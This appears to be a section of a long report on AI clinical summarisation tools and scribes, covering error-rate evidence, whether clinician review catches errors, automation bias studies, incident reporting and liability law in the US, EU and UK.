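The table shows the best result each evaluation could have achieved, which assumes that it found no serious errors. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians rated 356 of the 7,545 notes that an AI scribe had drafted for them. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* is about a tool in Kenyan clinics that advises clinicians and does not summarise records, but it shows that a panel of doctors can review a much larger sample.

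| Evaluation | Sample | Highest serious-error rate still possible if it had found none |
|---|---|---|
| *OmitEHR* | 25 summaries | 12% |
| Stanford discharge pilot | 100 summaries | 3% |
| San Francisco comparison | 100 stays | 3% |
| Kahl and colleagues | 147 summaries | 2% |
| Mehri and colleagues | 292 summaries | 1% |
| AI scribe pilot | 356 notes | 0.8% |
| Asgari and colleagues | 450 notes | 0.7% |
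| Shah and colleagues | 719 summaries, checked by a model | 0.4% |
| Kenyan decision support | 1,469 patient records | 0.2% |

None of the summarisation studies could have shown an error rate below 0.1%, even with perfect results, and their results were not perfect. Asgari and colleagues tested 18 versions on 25 consultations each, but their comparisons follow the same consultation from one version to the next, so the 450 notes represent far fewer than 450 patients. At Duke, a manual review of 187 claims found no fabricated content. By the same rule, up to 1.6% of claims could still be fabricated, and the claims seem to have come from only five patients.

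The 0.1% target is debatable. At that rate, a hospital that discharges 3,000 patients a month would still send out about three dangerous summaries a month, but doctors' own letters may be worse. Nobody has measured serious errors in doctors' letters on a large enough sample to tell. A fair test would have to check several thousand of the tool's summaries and several thousand doctors' letters against the full records, perhaps as part of the FDA's proposed benchmarks.

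### Why a result can stop being valid

A good test result applies only to the version of the tool and the setting that were tested. For example, Asgari and colleagues tried to improve a tool's notes by having the model extract the facts from a transcript before writing the note. Across 25 notes, major hallucinations rose from 4 with an earlier version to 25, and major omissions rose from 24 to 47. The team found the increase because it checked every version by hand, and it rejected the extra step. A different change to the prompt reduced major hallucinations to 1 and major omissions to 10.

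A new underlying model is a bigger change than a new prompt, and it could also make the summaries better or worse. Most newer models are probably better on average, but they may make new kinds of mistakes. A hospital that had checked 300 summaries without finding a serious error would have to check another 300 after the update to make the same statistical claim. A hospital that does not control the model, like the Dutch one, cannot choose to keep the version it tested.

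Stanford has a partial solution for tasks that never change, such as screening patients for transfer to another unit. For each task, it keeps a set of real records with clinician-approved answers and reruns the set whenever a supplier updates or withdraws a model. Staff also periodically re-extract some of the records to detect retrieval failures and changes in how clinicians document care. This works less well for open-ended requests, because nobody can write the correct answers in advance. For those, Shah and colleagues rely on samples and user feedback, which only about 5% of users leave. The UC San Diego physicians sometimes marked a summary as positive and then described a fault in the comment box, so a count of positive ratings would miss some problems.

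Moving a tool to a new ward can have an even larger effect. In two early pilots at Stanford, physicians in an ear, nose and throat clinic could use two-thirds of the summaries that a model prepared before appointments. When the team tried the same general approach for nurses' shift handovers, only one-eighth were usable. The nurses' summaries drew on different data, such as measurements charted during the shift, and needed substantial changes to the prompt. Results also varied between departments at the Dutch hospital. Scores for correctness were close to the maximum in dentistry and orthopaedics but ranged from 2 to 5 in neurology, which contributed only 27 summaries, so a neurologist would not see this variation in a hospital average of 5 out of 5.

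A summariser that passed its tests on records written by people could perform worse a few years later, even if the tool and the ward stay the same. As hospitals use more AI, more of the text it reads will come from other models. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026), researchers inserted AI-written content, including possible diagnoses, into old hospital records and asked models to summarise them. A clinician reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and judged that the records did not support 14 of the inserted diagnoses. Seven of those 14 reappeared in the new summaries, and the clinician thought five of them would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. The experiment was small and used artificial notes, and the models presented the diagnoses as possibilities, not facts.

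## Whether clinician review catches the errors

British and American regulators and hospitals' own safety cases all rely to some degree on a clinician reading the tool's draft. If reviewers miss many errors, these arrangements protect patients less than they seem to.

Relying on review is reasonable because a clinician who was in the room knows what the patient said and has to answer for the note, and so has good reason to read the draft and correct it before signing. Researchers often treat it as a fact that clinicians do this. Jeong, Byun and colleagues, who worked with the scribe company Abridge, describe drafts in *Actionable Feedback* (2026) as "closely reviewed and revised by a clinician", but do not measure how closely clinicians review them.

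Researchers studied 30,000 consultations recorded by an AI scribe in routine use and estimated that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the model's input did not support. Such a change might come from something the clinician saw but nobody said aloud. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* reports that doctors mostly added text. They added a median of 50 words to drafts with a median length of 168 words, and deleted a median of zero.

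Clinicians who were present add missing facts, but it is less clear that they remove false ones, because edit logs contain only the errors someone noticed.

### Checking a summary of a long record

The doctor who signs a discharge summary may have first met the patient that morning. In the test case, a doctor who stopped the anticoagulant on the second day would see the mistake at once, but a colleague who took over on the ninth day would see nothing unusual in the drug list.

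A clinician could find a summary's mistakes by reading the record, but hospitals buy these tools to spare doctors that work. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians summarising simulated GP records needed over seven minutes on average just to read and absorb each one. The researchers thought this unrealistic in a ten-minute appointment. A hospital stay usually produces much more text. People also tend to defer to software more when its output is harder to check independently, according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

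Omissions are harder to catch than false statements. The review *For the record* explains that finding an omission means recognising what is absent, whereas a false statement is on the page. Clinicians who remember the conversation can do this. When physicians in an AI scribe pilot rated their own notes, they found omissions in 18% of them, more than any other kind of error (Medical Economics, 2026). A doctor who never knew about a bleed that the draft omits has no such memory to compare it with.

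Some errors are easy to catch because they are absurd. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, a Dutch cardiology clinic reports that its scribe turned pantoprazole, a stomach drug, into the Dutch word for plant care, and nebivolol, a heart drug, into a statement that the patient was having no fun. The clinic also caught the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a cardiology note, after a patient had talked about their cancer treatment. That error is more worrying because a reader who had not heard the conversation might well have believed it. Duke's wrong dose totals were similarly plausible.

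### Drafts with planted errors

Joshua Biro and colleagues measured clinician review directly in 2025 by planting errors in AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. They asked 20 primary care doctors to answer simulated messages, and four of the drafts contained errors. On average the doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors, and they sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited.

The experiment was small, and the doctors may have taken less care because no real patient could be harmed, or more care because they knew researchers were watching. But a doctor answering a simulated patient has no memory of a consultation to rely on, so in this respect the task is more like checking a discharge summary than a scribe's note. The errors should have been easier to find, because a message is much shorter than the record of a hospital stay.

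If doctors missed the same share of errors in discharge summaries, a tool that made a serious error in one draft out of 100 would still lead to a faulty letter for one patient in 150. Nobody seems to have published the equivalent experiment on discharge summaries, so this is only an illustration.

Mistakes in AI-drafted messages can take up doctors' time, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026). It describes a study of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors in a rural health system that uses AI to draft replies. This gives busy doctors a bad incentive, because they have to spend time correcting any error they catch but usually notice no consequences when they miss one.

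### Wrong advice from a language model

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested for it in a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. One group saw the model's normal advice, while the other saw advice into which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases.

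Physicians offered flawed advice from the model scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. They chose the correct diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so some of those offered flawed advice never saw the planted errors.

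This shows that the physicians could still be misled despite their training, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped. It also had no group working without AI, so some of the gap could come from the first group benefiting from good advice rather than from the second group being misled.

Other experiments suggest that wrong AI advice makes clinicians less accurate. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI recommendations reduced accuracy below the level achieved without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the last 40 images. On those images, inexperienced readers gave the right rating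 19.8% of the time, compared with 79.7% when the suggestion was correct. For very experienced readers, the figures were 45.5% and 82.3%.

These results apply most directly to Version C of the discharge tool, which suggests a diagnosis or treatment. They also bear on the FDA's condition that clinicians not rely mainly on decision-support software. They are weaker evidence about Version A, because accepting a wrong diagnosis is a different mistake from failing to notice a wrong line in a drug list. Fluent, confident prose may make people trust it more, but *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the studies it reviewed did not test this directly.

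The experiments also contained far more errors than real drafts probably do. The suggestions were wrong for 30% of the later mammograms and for half of the cases in the Pakistani trial. A doctor who has signed 200 good drafts in a row has more reason to relax than a radiologist who has just seen several bad suggestions, so reviewers could miss a larger share of errors in real use. But doctors also know their real patients and have more at stake, and it is hard to say which effect is larger.

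### What clinicians change in real drafts

In the AI scribe pilot, 31 physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unedited, according to the vendor's figures, with wide differences between physicians (*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*). The percentage of unedited notes alone does not show whether physicians missed errors, because an unedited note may have been correct.

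Clinicians also differ in how much they edit AI drafts. In *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026), 28 clinicians (13.5% of those studied) made far larger changes than the others and probably restructured whole drafts. A hospital that relies on review therefore gets very different amounts of it, depending on who is on duty.

*Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* found that clinicians corrected mistakes and restored missing details, but also rewrote text to suit their specialty and to stand up to billing and legal scrutiny. Some used the draft only for sections they considered more reliable, which is a sensible precaution if they are right about which sections are reliable.

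Clinicians also tend to make drafts more cautious. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that when clinicians replaced a passage, they added hedging words more often than they removed them. This may be because the scribes state things with more certainty than the conversation justified. If so, the excess certainty stays in the note when a rushed reviewer leaves the draft unchanged.

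Edits may not improve the note much either. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), primary care doctors oversaw simulated consultations by g-AMIE, an experimental Google system, and by human clinicians. They judged that 40% of the items they reviewed needed an edit for a clinically significant reason, most often in the treatment plan. But when independent evaluators compared edited and unedited notes, they found no statistically significant improvement in the quality of care, including the suitability of the diagnoses and plans. Many edits only shortened the text. The evaluators may have missed small but important corrections, so editing may still be useful, but heavy editing is not good evidence of safety.

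There is little direct evidence about how editing changes over time. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* points out that few researchers have compared real drafts with the final notes, and that following the same clinicians for months is harder still. A falling edit rate could mean either that the drafts have improved or that clinicians have stopped reading them carefully. Vendors make these explanations harder to separate by changing the product. In *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, the slides on their University of Wisconsin trial, Afshar and Baumann (2026) warn that an AI scribe in week 15 may not work as it did in week 2, and that the hospital gets no notice of updates.

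Clinicians who review notes instead of writing them may also remember less of the visit, and that memory is the main advantage of having been in the room. Medical Economics mentions anecdotal reports of clinicians who did not recognise their own notes or could not remember a patient at the next visit. The possibility deserves a proper study.

### The randomised trials of AI scribes

Randomised trials of AI scribes have measured time and burnout much better than safety. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) trial that randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians to one of two scribes or to their usual note-writing. The Wisconsin trial gave 66 practitioners the same scribe in three waves, in random order. At Duke, Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues compared two scribes among 160 clinicians who each used both (*Comparing ambient scribes*,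 2026).

| Trial | Time | Burnout | Errors and safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA | 9.5% less time in notes with Nabla; no significant change with Microsoft's DAX | Small improvements with both scribes | Doctors reported significant inaccuracies "occasionally"; one mild adverse event |
| Wisconsin | About 22 minutes less documentation a day | Down 0.44 points on a scale from 1 to 5 | Average accuracy score of 4.44 out of 5 for 7,966 notes, from a model judge |
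| Duke | One scribe saved about 3 minutes a day more than the other | Personal and work burnout fell with both | No safety result in the abstract |

AI scribes seem to reduce burnout, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. Burnout was a secondary outcome in the UCLA trial, and the researchers say that larger trials need to confirm the result. The meta-analysis *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* notes that most of the research concerns two vendors' products. Its prediction interval for burnout includes the possibility of no effect, so a hospital that introduced a scribe could plausibly see no change.

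The time savings from AI scribes are modest. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* describes an observational study by Rotenstein and colleagues of 8,581 clinicians at five American institutions. Clinicians who adopted an AI scribe spent 16 minutes less on documentation for every eight hours of scheduled appointments. A clinician who saw 16 patients in that time would save one minute per patient, so one more minute spent checking each note would use up the saving.

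*The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026) compared clinicians' AI-assisted notes with the same clinicians' other notes across 14 emergency departments. The clinicians typed 722 fewer characters in the AI-assisted notes but spent as long editing them. Perhaps they used the time saved on typing to read the draft, which would be good for safety, but the study did not measure how accurate the signed notes were.

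The UCLA trial provides only limited evidence that AI scribes are safe. Physicians used the scribes in about 15,000 visits and reported one mild adverse event, but Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *One note in three* that the trial collected errors by survey and did not audit the notes. Doctors can report only the errors they notice, and a missing allergy might cause harm months later in another clinic. HealthDay's *Background AI Scribe Can Help Doctors During Patient Visits* reports that omissions were the most common inaccuracy the doctors noticed. It quotes John Mafi, the senior researcher, as saying the technology needs "active physician oversight, not passive acceptance", but the trial did not test whether such oversight works.

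The Wisconsin scores are averages of ratings by a language model, and language-model judges have weaknesses, particularly with omissions. The standard deviation for accuracy was 0.93, so a substantial minority of notes must have scored well below the average.

None of these trials tested summaries of a hospital record. All three took place mainly in outpatient clinics, where review is easier because the clinician who signs the note has usually just seen the patient.

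### Incident reports and the HSSIB investigation

Few incidents have been reported, which could mean that review catches most errors or that many incidents go unreported. HSJ reported that the MHRA had received only five reports about ambient voice technology in 12 months through its Yellow Card scheme, which collects safety reports from staff and the public. The reports concerned incorrect information, errors in saving files and patients' consent. Experts told HSJ that they would have expected more reports, and that many providers did not know about the scheme or were too busy to use it.

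Five reports cannot show that the tools are safe, because nobody knows how many incidents went unreported. Even a careful hospital might not connect an incident with the tool. If a GP restarts an anticoagulant because of an error in a discharge letter and the patient bleeds again, an investigator would naturally ask why the doctor who signed the letter made a mistake. Unless the hospital keeps the original draft, nobody can tell whether the model or the doctor introduced the error. The MHRA may also receive fewer reports now that it treats most tools that only summarise as administrative software.

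On 6 August 2026, eight days after the MHRA published its guidance, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates patient safety in England, announced an investigation. In *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals*, HSSIB explains that use of the technology is growing quickly while people do not fully understand its safety implications, and that research and national work have focused more on efficiency than on risk. HSSIB also saw signs that the ways of recognising and reporting AI incidents are not mature enough to show whether new risks are being identified.

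An HSSIB investigation will examine how the technology has contributed, or could contribute, to patient harm, what the safety risks are, and how people understand accountability for them locally and nationally. It will focus on adult care in acute hospitals, and HSSIB expects to publish in summer 2027. Mills & Reeve expects the investigation to cover products that are not medical devices, which would make it one of the few outside examinations of such products.

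An investigation of this kind can explain how a reviewer missed an error, for example because the ward was short of staff or the screen hid the drug chart, but it cannot show how often reviewers miss errors. HSSIB's investigation may also exclude record-only tools like Epic's, although its description of the technology includes products that generate letters and summaries.

### Aids to review

Vendors and researchers have proposed several ways to help reviewers. Few of them have evidence from summaries.

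Source links are the most common aid to review. Duke's Scout has them, but its randomised trial compared the whole tool with the record system alone, so it did not measure the links' separate effect. Links would also help little in the test case. A doctor who clicked on "anticoagulant: current" would open the clerking note, which does list the drug, and might feel reassured. The summary would not link to the later entry that stopped the drug, because it omits that fact.

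A tool could also explain its reasoning, but *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. This is a reason to test links, but not to assume that they fail, because links lead to evidence the model did not write.

Highlighting the sentences in which a model has low confidence would direct readers' attention to them. There seems to be no published trial of this for clinical summaries. It would help only if the model's confidence were low where the summary was wrong, and a model given only the clerking note could have high confidence in a wrong statement about the patient's anticoagulant. Readers might also check the unmarked sentences less.

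Forced checks make the reviewer do something before signing, such as confirming each medicine against the drug chart. The closest test of this approach is a 2014 trial of cognitive forcing, which makes people stop and reconsider a diagnosis. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that it failed to reduce diagnostic errors among medical students. But the trial did not involve AI drafts, and asking people to think again is vaguer than sending them to a particular document. A check against the drug chart would have caught the anticoagulant error if the chart was up to date.

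Fox and colleagues' results suggest where to put such checks. They ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and found that errors were concentrated in allergies and medicines, invented patient identities, and physical examinations that could not have happened because the consultation was by telephone. A short checklist on these points would take little effort, but whether it would help clinicians catch more errors is untested. Record summaries would need a different list.

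An AI checker could also review summaries alongside the clinician. Fox and colleagues cite a benchmark in which the best AI checker, given the patient's record, agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of statements in hospital-course summaries. The benchmark did not test whether the summaries left anything out. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* adds that a second reader helps only if it does not fail on the same cases as the first. For example, if a doctor and a checker each miss half of the errors, together they miss a quarter when their mistakes are unrelated, but half when they miss the same ones. A hospital could measure this overlap on a set of summaries with known errors before paying for the checker.

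Digital Health's *NHS AI scribe rollout should include national oversight, report finds* describes research in which many UK participants asked for audits and spot checks of AI scribes. Hospitals and clinics have carried out audits, but not always independent ones. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians audited a random selection of their own notes, so they could easily miss the same errors they had missed when signing.

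Audit results also depend heavily on the instructions given to auditors. When Fox and colleagues had a language model review the same 1,295 suspected errors twice, it confirmed 9.3% under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. Human auditors may vary less, but a hospital that wants to know whether its notes are improving should write down its standard and use it in every audit. It also needs to check both drafts and signed summaries against the record to find out how many errors its doctors catch.

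## Who is liable when a wrong summary harms a patient

Suppose nobody catches the error in the test case. The discharge summary lists the stopped anticoagulant as current, a hospital doctor signs it, the patient's GP relies on it and prescribes the drug, and the patient bleeds again and spends a month in hospital. Device law can keep a bad product off the market, but to get compensation the patient has to bring a claim against the doctor who signed, the GP, the hospital, the maker of the tool, the developer of the model inside it, or several of them.

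Most such claims are for negligence. The patient must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and fell below the standard the law expects, and that this failure caused the injury. In a product liability claim, the patient must prove that a defect in a product caused the injury, but usually not that anybody was careless. In either type of claim, the patient must show that the second bleed would probably not have happened without the drug. A defendant will point out that somebody who has bled once can bleed again without taking any drug.

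### The two doctors

Courts compare the signing doctor with other doctors. In England, the test from the Bolam case of 1957 protects a doctor who acted in a way that a responsible body of medical opinion would accept. The Bolitho case of 1997 added that this opinion must stand up to logical scrutiny. American courts apply much the same test, usually with expert witnesses on each side.

The patient has a good case over the drug list. Doctors should check a patient's medicines against the drug chart at discharge whether or not a model wrote the draft, and a drug that the ward stopped after a bleed is an obvious one to check. The doctor might argue that busy colleagues also miss mistakes in drafts, as most of the doctors did in the experiment with planted errors, but a court can find a practice careless even if it is common.

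The claim is weaker if the error is an omission. A doctor who first met the patient that morning would have had to read the whole record to find a specialist's advice to restart the drug, and an expert witness might well say that few doctors do that before signing a discharge letter. The patient would then have been harmed by an error that no individual was careless in missing.

Doctors also have a professional duty to keep accurate records. Breaking it does not by itself entitle a patient to compensation, but it is useful evidence of negligence. The same is true of breaking laws such as the one in Texas that requires practitioners to review some AI-created records.

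The GP has a better defence, since a GP can normally trust a hospital's letter about what happened in hospital. That defence is weaker if the letter describes the bleed and still lists the anticoagulant, because the contradiction should prompt a phone call. If the model also left out the bleed, the GP had no warning. A mistake by the GP would not usually free the hospital doctor from liability, because English and American courts generally treat an ordinary later medical error as a foreseeable result of the first one. Both doctors may argue that the patient was partly at fault, for example if a nurse had explained that the drug was to stop and the patient took it anyway.

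### The hospital

A hospital is liable for the negligence of its employees, so in Britain the patient normally claims against the hospital, not the doctor. Many American doctors are independent contractors. The patient may still be able to sue the hospital if it presented the doctor as one of its own staff, but the rules differ between states.

The hospital can also be negligent itself, in choosing, setting up or monitoring the tool. The patient would have to show that a reasonable hospital would have done more and that doing more would have prevented the injury. This is easier to show if the fault was common. If the tool never collected the type of note in which the hospital recorded stopped drugs, making one summary in 20 wrong, a check of 60 summaries would almost certainly have revealed the problem. If the model makes such an error once in 500 summaries, the hospital can fairly argue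 that no affordable local test would have found it.

An English hospital's hazard log could be important evidence. If the log includes the hazard "summary lists a stopped drug as current", with clinician review as the only safeguard, it proves that the hospital foresaw the injury. This could tempt hospitals to write vague logs, although a hospital with no sensible entry for the most common kind of error would look worse.

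An American hospital that skips local testing might argue in its defence that about four in ten hospitals using simpler predictive models had not tested the models' accuracy locally. This argument gets weaker as following guidance such as the Joint Commission's becomes normal practice.

### Suing the maker in the United States

American product liability law developed around physical goods. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of the law, defines a product mainly as tangible personal property, and many courts have treated software as a service or as information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became severely ill after relying on an encyclopedia to identify wild mushrooms. A federal appeals court refused to treat the book's contents as a product, though it suggested in passing that software might be different.

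A summarisation tool is hard to classify as either a product or information. The tool is software, but the patient was harmed by a false sentence it wrote, so a court could accept that software is a product and still decide that a drug list is information.

Courts are becoming more willing to hear such claims. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character Technologies over the design of its chatbot app, after the death of a teenager who had used it. A patient can also allege ordinary negligence, which does not require the software to count as a product. In 2022 a federal appeals court revived a claim against Cerner, which sells hospital record systems, by a patient who suffered brain damage after surgery. The patient alleged that Cerner's ordering screen had scheduled oxygen checks for the wrong time. That case is probably the closest precedent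 for the anticoagulant error, because in both a clinician used software that introduced false or misleading information into the patient's care.

The maker's best argument is that a clinician was supposed to check the summary. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, which courts developed for prescription drugs and devices, a company has to warn the doctor, rather than the patient, of a product's risks. A maker that told the hospital its drafts may contain mistakes and that a doctor must check them can argue that it met this duty. Strictly, the doctrine applies only to claims about warnings, but the maker can also use the doctor's signature against a design claim by arguing that the doctor's failure to check caused the injury.

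Clinician review helps keep Version A, the plain draft, outside device law, and it shifts blame from the maker to the clinician if the product harms a patient. The maker of Version D, which files summaries and places orders by itself, cannot shift blame this way because no clinician reviews the output.

Some device makers have another defence, because in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) the Supreme Court barred most state-law claims over devices that had passed premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review. Devices cleared through the easier 510(k) route usually do not get this protection. Neither does software outside device law, so a maker that avoids FDA review also gives up the strongest legal protection that review can provide.

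The model developer is harder to hold liable. American courts generally hold a component supplier liable only if the component was itself defective or the supplier took a substantial part in designing the finished product. If the tool gave the model the clerking note but not the later entry that stopped the drug, the model summarised what it received, and the fault lies in the product maker's retrieval step. If the model received both notes but its summary did not reflect the later one, the patient has an argument against the developer, but would need the logged input to make it.

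### What contracts and insurers do with the risk

The patient has no contract with the vendor, but the hospital does, and that contract often determines who finally pays. In *JAMA* in 2009, Ross Koppel and David Kreda described how record-system vendors used "hold harmless" clauses to shift liability to hospitals and clinicians, even for faults the vendor knew about. The vendors reasoned that clinicians are trained to notice errors. Software contracts commonly limit the vendor's total liability as well, often to about a year's fees.

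In an invented example, a hospital pays $300,000 a year for the discharge tool, and the contract caps the vendor's liability at that amount. The patient wins $2 million from the hospital. Even if the vendor was mostly at fault, the hospital recovers at most $300,000 from it and bears at least $1.7 million itself. The cap does not bind the patient, who could sue the vendor directly, but that claim has the difficulties already described.

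*Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* (Brady, 2026) connects the risk to mistakes that are hard to detect. Malpractice insurers generally tell doctors to read every draft before signing it and to tell patients about the tool. Following this advice protects doctors, but a doctor who admits to skimming drafts also admits to having ignored it.

A malpractice policy will probably cover an ordinary failure to check a note, whether a person or a tool drafted it. The vendor's insurance is less certain to cover a claim. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. A start-up's promise to compensate a hospital is worth little if its insurer has excluded the claim and the company has no money, so a hospital should ask to see the start-up's insurance policy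 as well as the written promise.

### The EU's new product liability law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) considerably changes the patient's position. It replaces rules from 1985 and covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 (corrected in May 2026 from 9 December). It states that software is a product. BVMed (2026), the German medical technology association, explained in slides on the German bill that this includes both cloud software and programs stored on the customer's own equipment.

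A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or the law requires. The patient still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but can get help with all the technical parts. A patient who shows a plausible case can ask the court to make the defendant disclose relevant evidence. For the discharge tool, that could include the confidential prompt, the list of notes that the tool retrieved and the maker's error tests. The maker cannot simply refuse to disclose evidence, though the court can protect trade secrets.

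The court must also presume that the product was defective in several situations, unless the maker proves otherwise.

| When the court presumes a defect | How this applies to the anticoagulant error |
|---|---|
| The maker fails to disclose relevant evidence | Helps if the maker withholds its prompt or has deleted its logs and cannot explain why |
| The product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm | Helps if the tool is a medical device that breaches device law; helps little with Version A if no such rules apply |
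| An obvious malfunction caused the damage | Doubtful, because a plausible wrong line in a drug list is not obvious |
| Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and a defect is likely | Probably the patient's best route |

As the table shows, if the tool is treated as paperwork rather than a device, the patient loses the most straightforward presumption of a defect, because few mandatory safety rules apply to the maker. A court can also presume that a defect caused the damage if the damage is typical of that kind of defect. For example, a bleed is typical when a letter wrongly recommends an anticoagulant.

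The maker's usual defence, that a doctor should have caught the error, is much weaker under the Directive, because a maker's liability to the patient is not reduced when a third party also made a mistake. The maker can still argue that the tool was not defective, since its labels present the output as a draft for review and the court must take labels and instructions into account. But the court must also consider reasonably foreseeable use, and there is good evidence that reviewers miss errors, so a maker can foresee that review will not be perfect.

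Makers can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence should not help much with hallucinations and omissions, which researchers have measured for years, but a maker might try it for a new kind of error. A maker remains liable for a defect introduced later by an update it controlled, such as a replacement of the model.

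The developer of the foundation model can be liable as the manufacturer of a defective component. It has a defence if the defect came from the design of the finished product, so whether the model received the later note matters in Europe too. If the developer and the maker of the finished tool are both liable, the patient can recover the full amount from either one. If an American company made the tool, the patient can also claim against its importer or authorised representative in the EU. Companies can divide the cost among themselves by contract, but no contract can limit the patient's rights.

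A hospital that builds its own tool could be sued under the Directive, which counts anyone who develops a product for their own use as a manufacturer. But the Directive ties first use to "a commercial activity", and a public hospital might argue that treating patients is not one. The exclusion for non-commercial open-source software raises related problems. The Directive changes little for a hospital that buys its tool, and a patient who sues it still has to prove negligence under national law.

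The European Commission proposed a separate law to make negligence claims involving AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament were split in October 2026 over bringing such rules back. For the anticoagulant patient, such a law might matter most in a claim against the hospital over how it chose and monitored the tool.

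### Which countries are ready

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer. Twelve more had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress.

Germany has since completed its reform of product liability law, with a parliamentary vote on 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*). Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, describes the law as the first comprehensive overhaul of German product liability since 1989 and expects the first court decisions to settle when a software error justifies damages. In Austria, consultation on a draft law ended on 12 November, but the government had still not sent a bill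 to parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

Delay matters to patients because a directive does not normally bind private companies until national law adopts it. A patient in a country that adopts it late would have to ask the court to interpret existing rules more broadly, or sue the state for the delay. The national versions also differ slightly. Reed Smith notes that Finland does not allow the undiscoverable-defect defence, and that Finland and Sweden proposed less demanding wording for the presumption based on technical difficulty. The same error could therefore be easier to prove in Finland than in Germany.

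The law also has a gap for tools that hospitals already use. The Dutch hospital's Epic tool reached the market before the cut-off, so it probably still falls under the 1985 rules, which do not specify whether stand-alone software is a product. It is unclear whether a new version with a different model would count as a new product, and lawyers for patients and vendors are likely to dispute this soon.

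### The position in the UK

An NHS patient in England who was harmed by a wrong drug list in a summary would claim against the hospital trust, which is responsible for its staff. NHS Resolution handles claims against the NHS and would pay any compensation from a scheme that trusts fund together. A similar state-backed scheme has covered NHS general practice since April 2019. The doctors would not normally pay anything themselves. The patient does not have to work out whether the model, the doctor or the hospital's settings caused the error, as long as someone the NHS is responsible for was negligent.

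This is simpler for the patient than the American system, but it leaves the cost with the NHS unless the trust recovers some of it from the supplier. Recovery depends largely on the contract, so NHS England's advice to settle responsibilities with the supplier in advance matters.

Doctors still answer to the General Medical Council (GMC), which requires them to keep clear, accurate and contemporaneous records and expects them to remain responsible for the decisions they make with AI. A doctor who routinely signed drafts without reading them could face a complaint even if no patient was hurt.

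Claims against the maker are harder in Great Britain than they will be in the EU. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 applies strict liability to goods and electricity, and it is doubtful whether that includes software that a hospital downloads or uses through the cloud. The Law Commission, which recommends law reforms for England and Wales, began reviewing the Act in 2025, partly because of software and AI. Until Parliament changes the law, patients would probably have to prove that the maker was negligent, with no legal presumption in their favour.

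Northern Ireland, however, has to implement the EU Directive by the same deadline as the member states, as CMS's *Transposition Time* explains. A patient in Belfast could therefore have a strict liability claim against the maker of a new tool when a patient in Liverpool injured by the same tool might not.

### What has reached the courts

As of early December 2026, no court in the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU seems to have ruled on who pays when a wrong AI summary injures a patient. In a 2024 *New England Journal of Medicine* article, Michelle Mello and Neel Guha reported finding only a few dozen American decisions about injuries involving software, and these concerned older kinds of software.

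The known lawsuits over AI scribes are mostly about recording patients. Becker's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use* reports that Jose Saucedo, a patient of Sharp HealthCare in San Diego, filed a proposed class action in a California state court in late November 2025. Saucedo alleges that a clinic used Abridge's scribe to record a July appointment without asking. KPBS (2025) reports that he also alleges the tool inserted statements into patients' notes that they "were advised" of the recording and had "consented". Sharp says it cannot comment on pending litigation.

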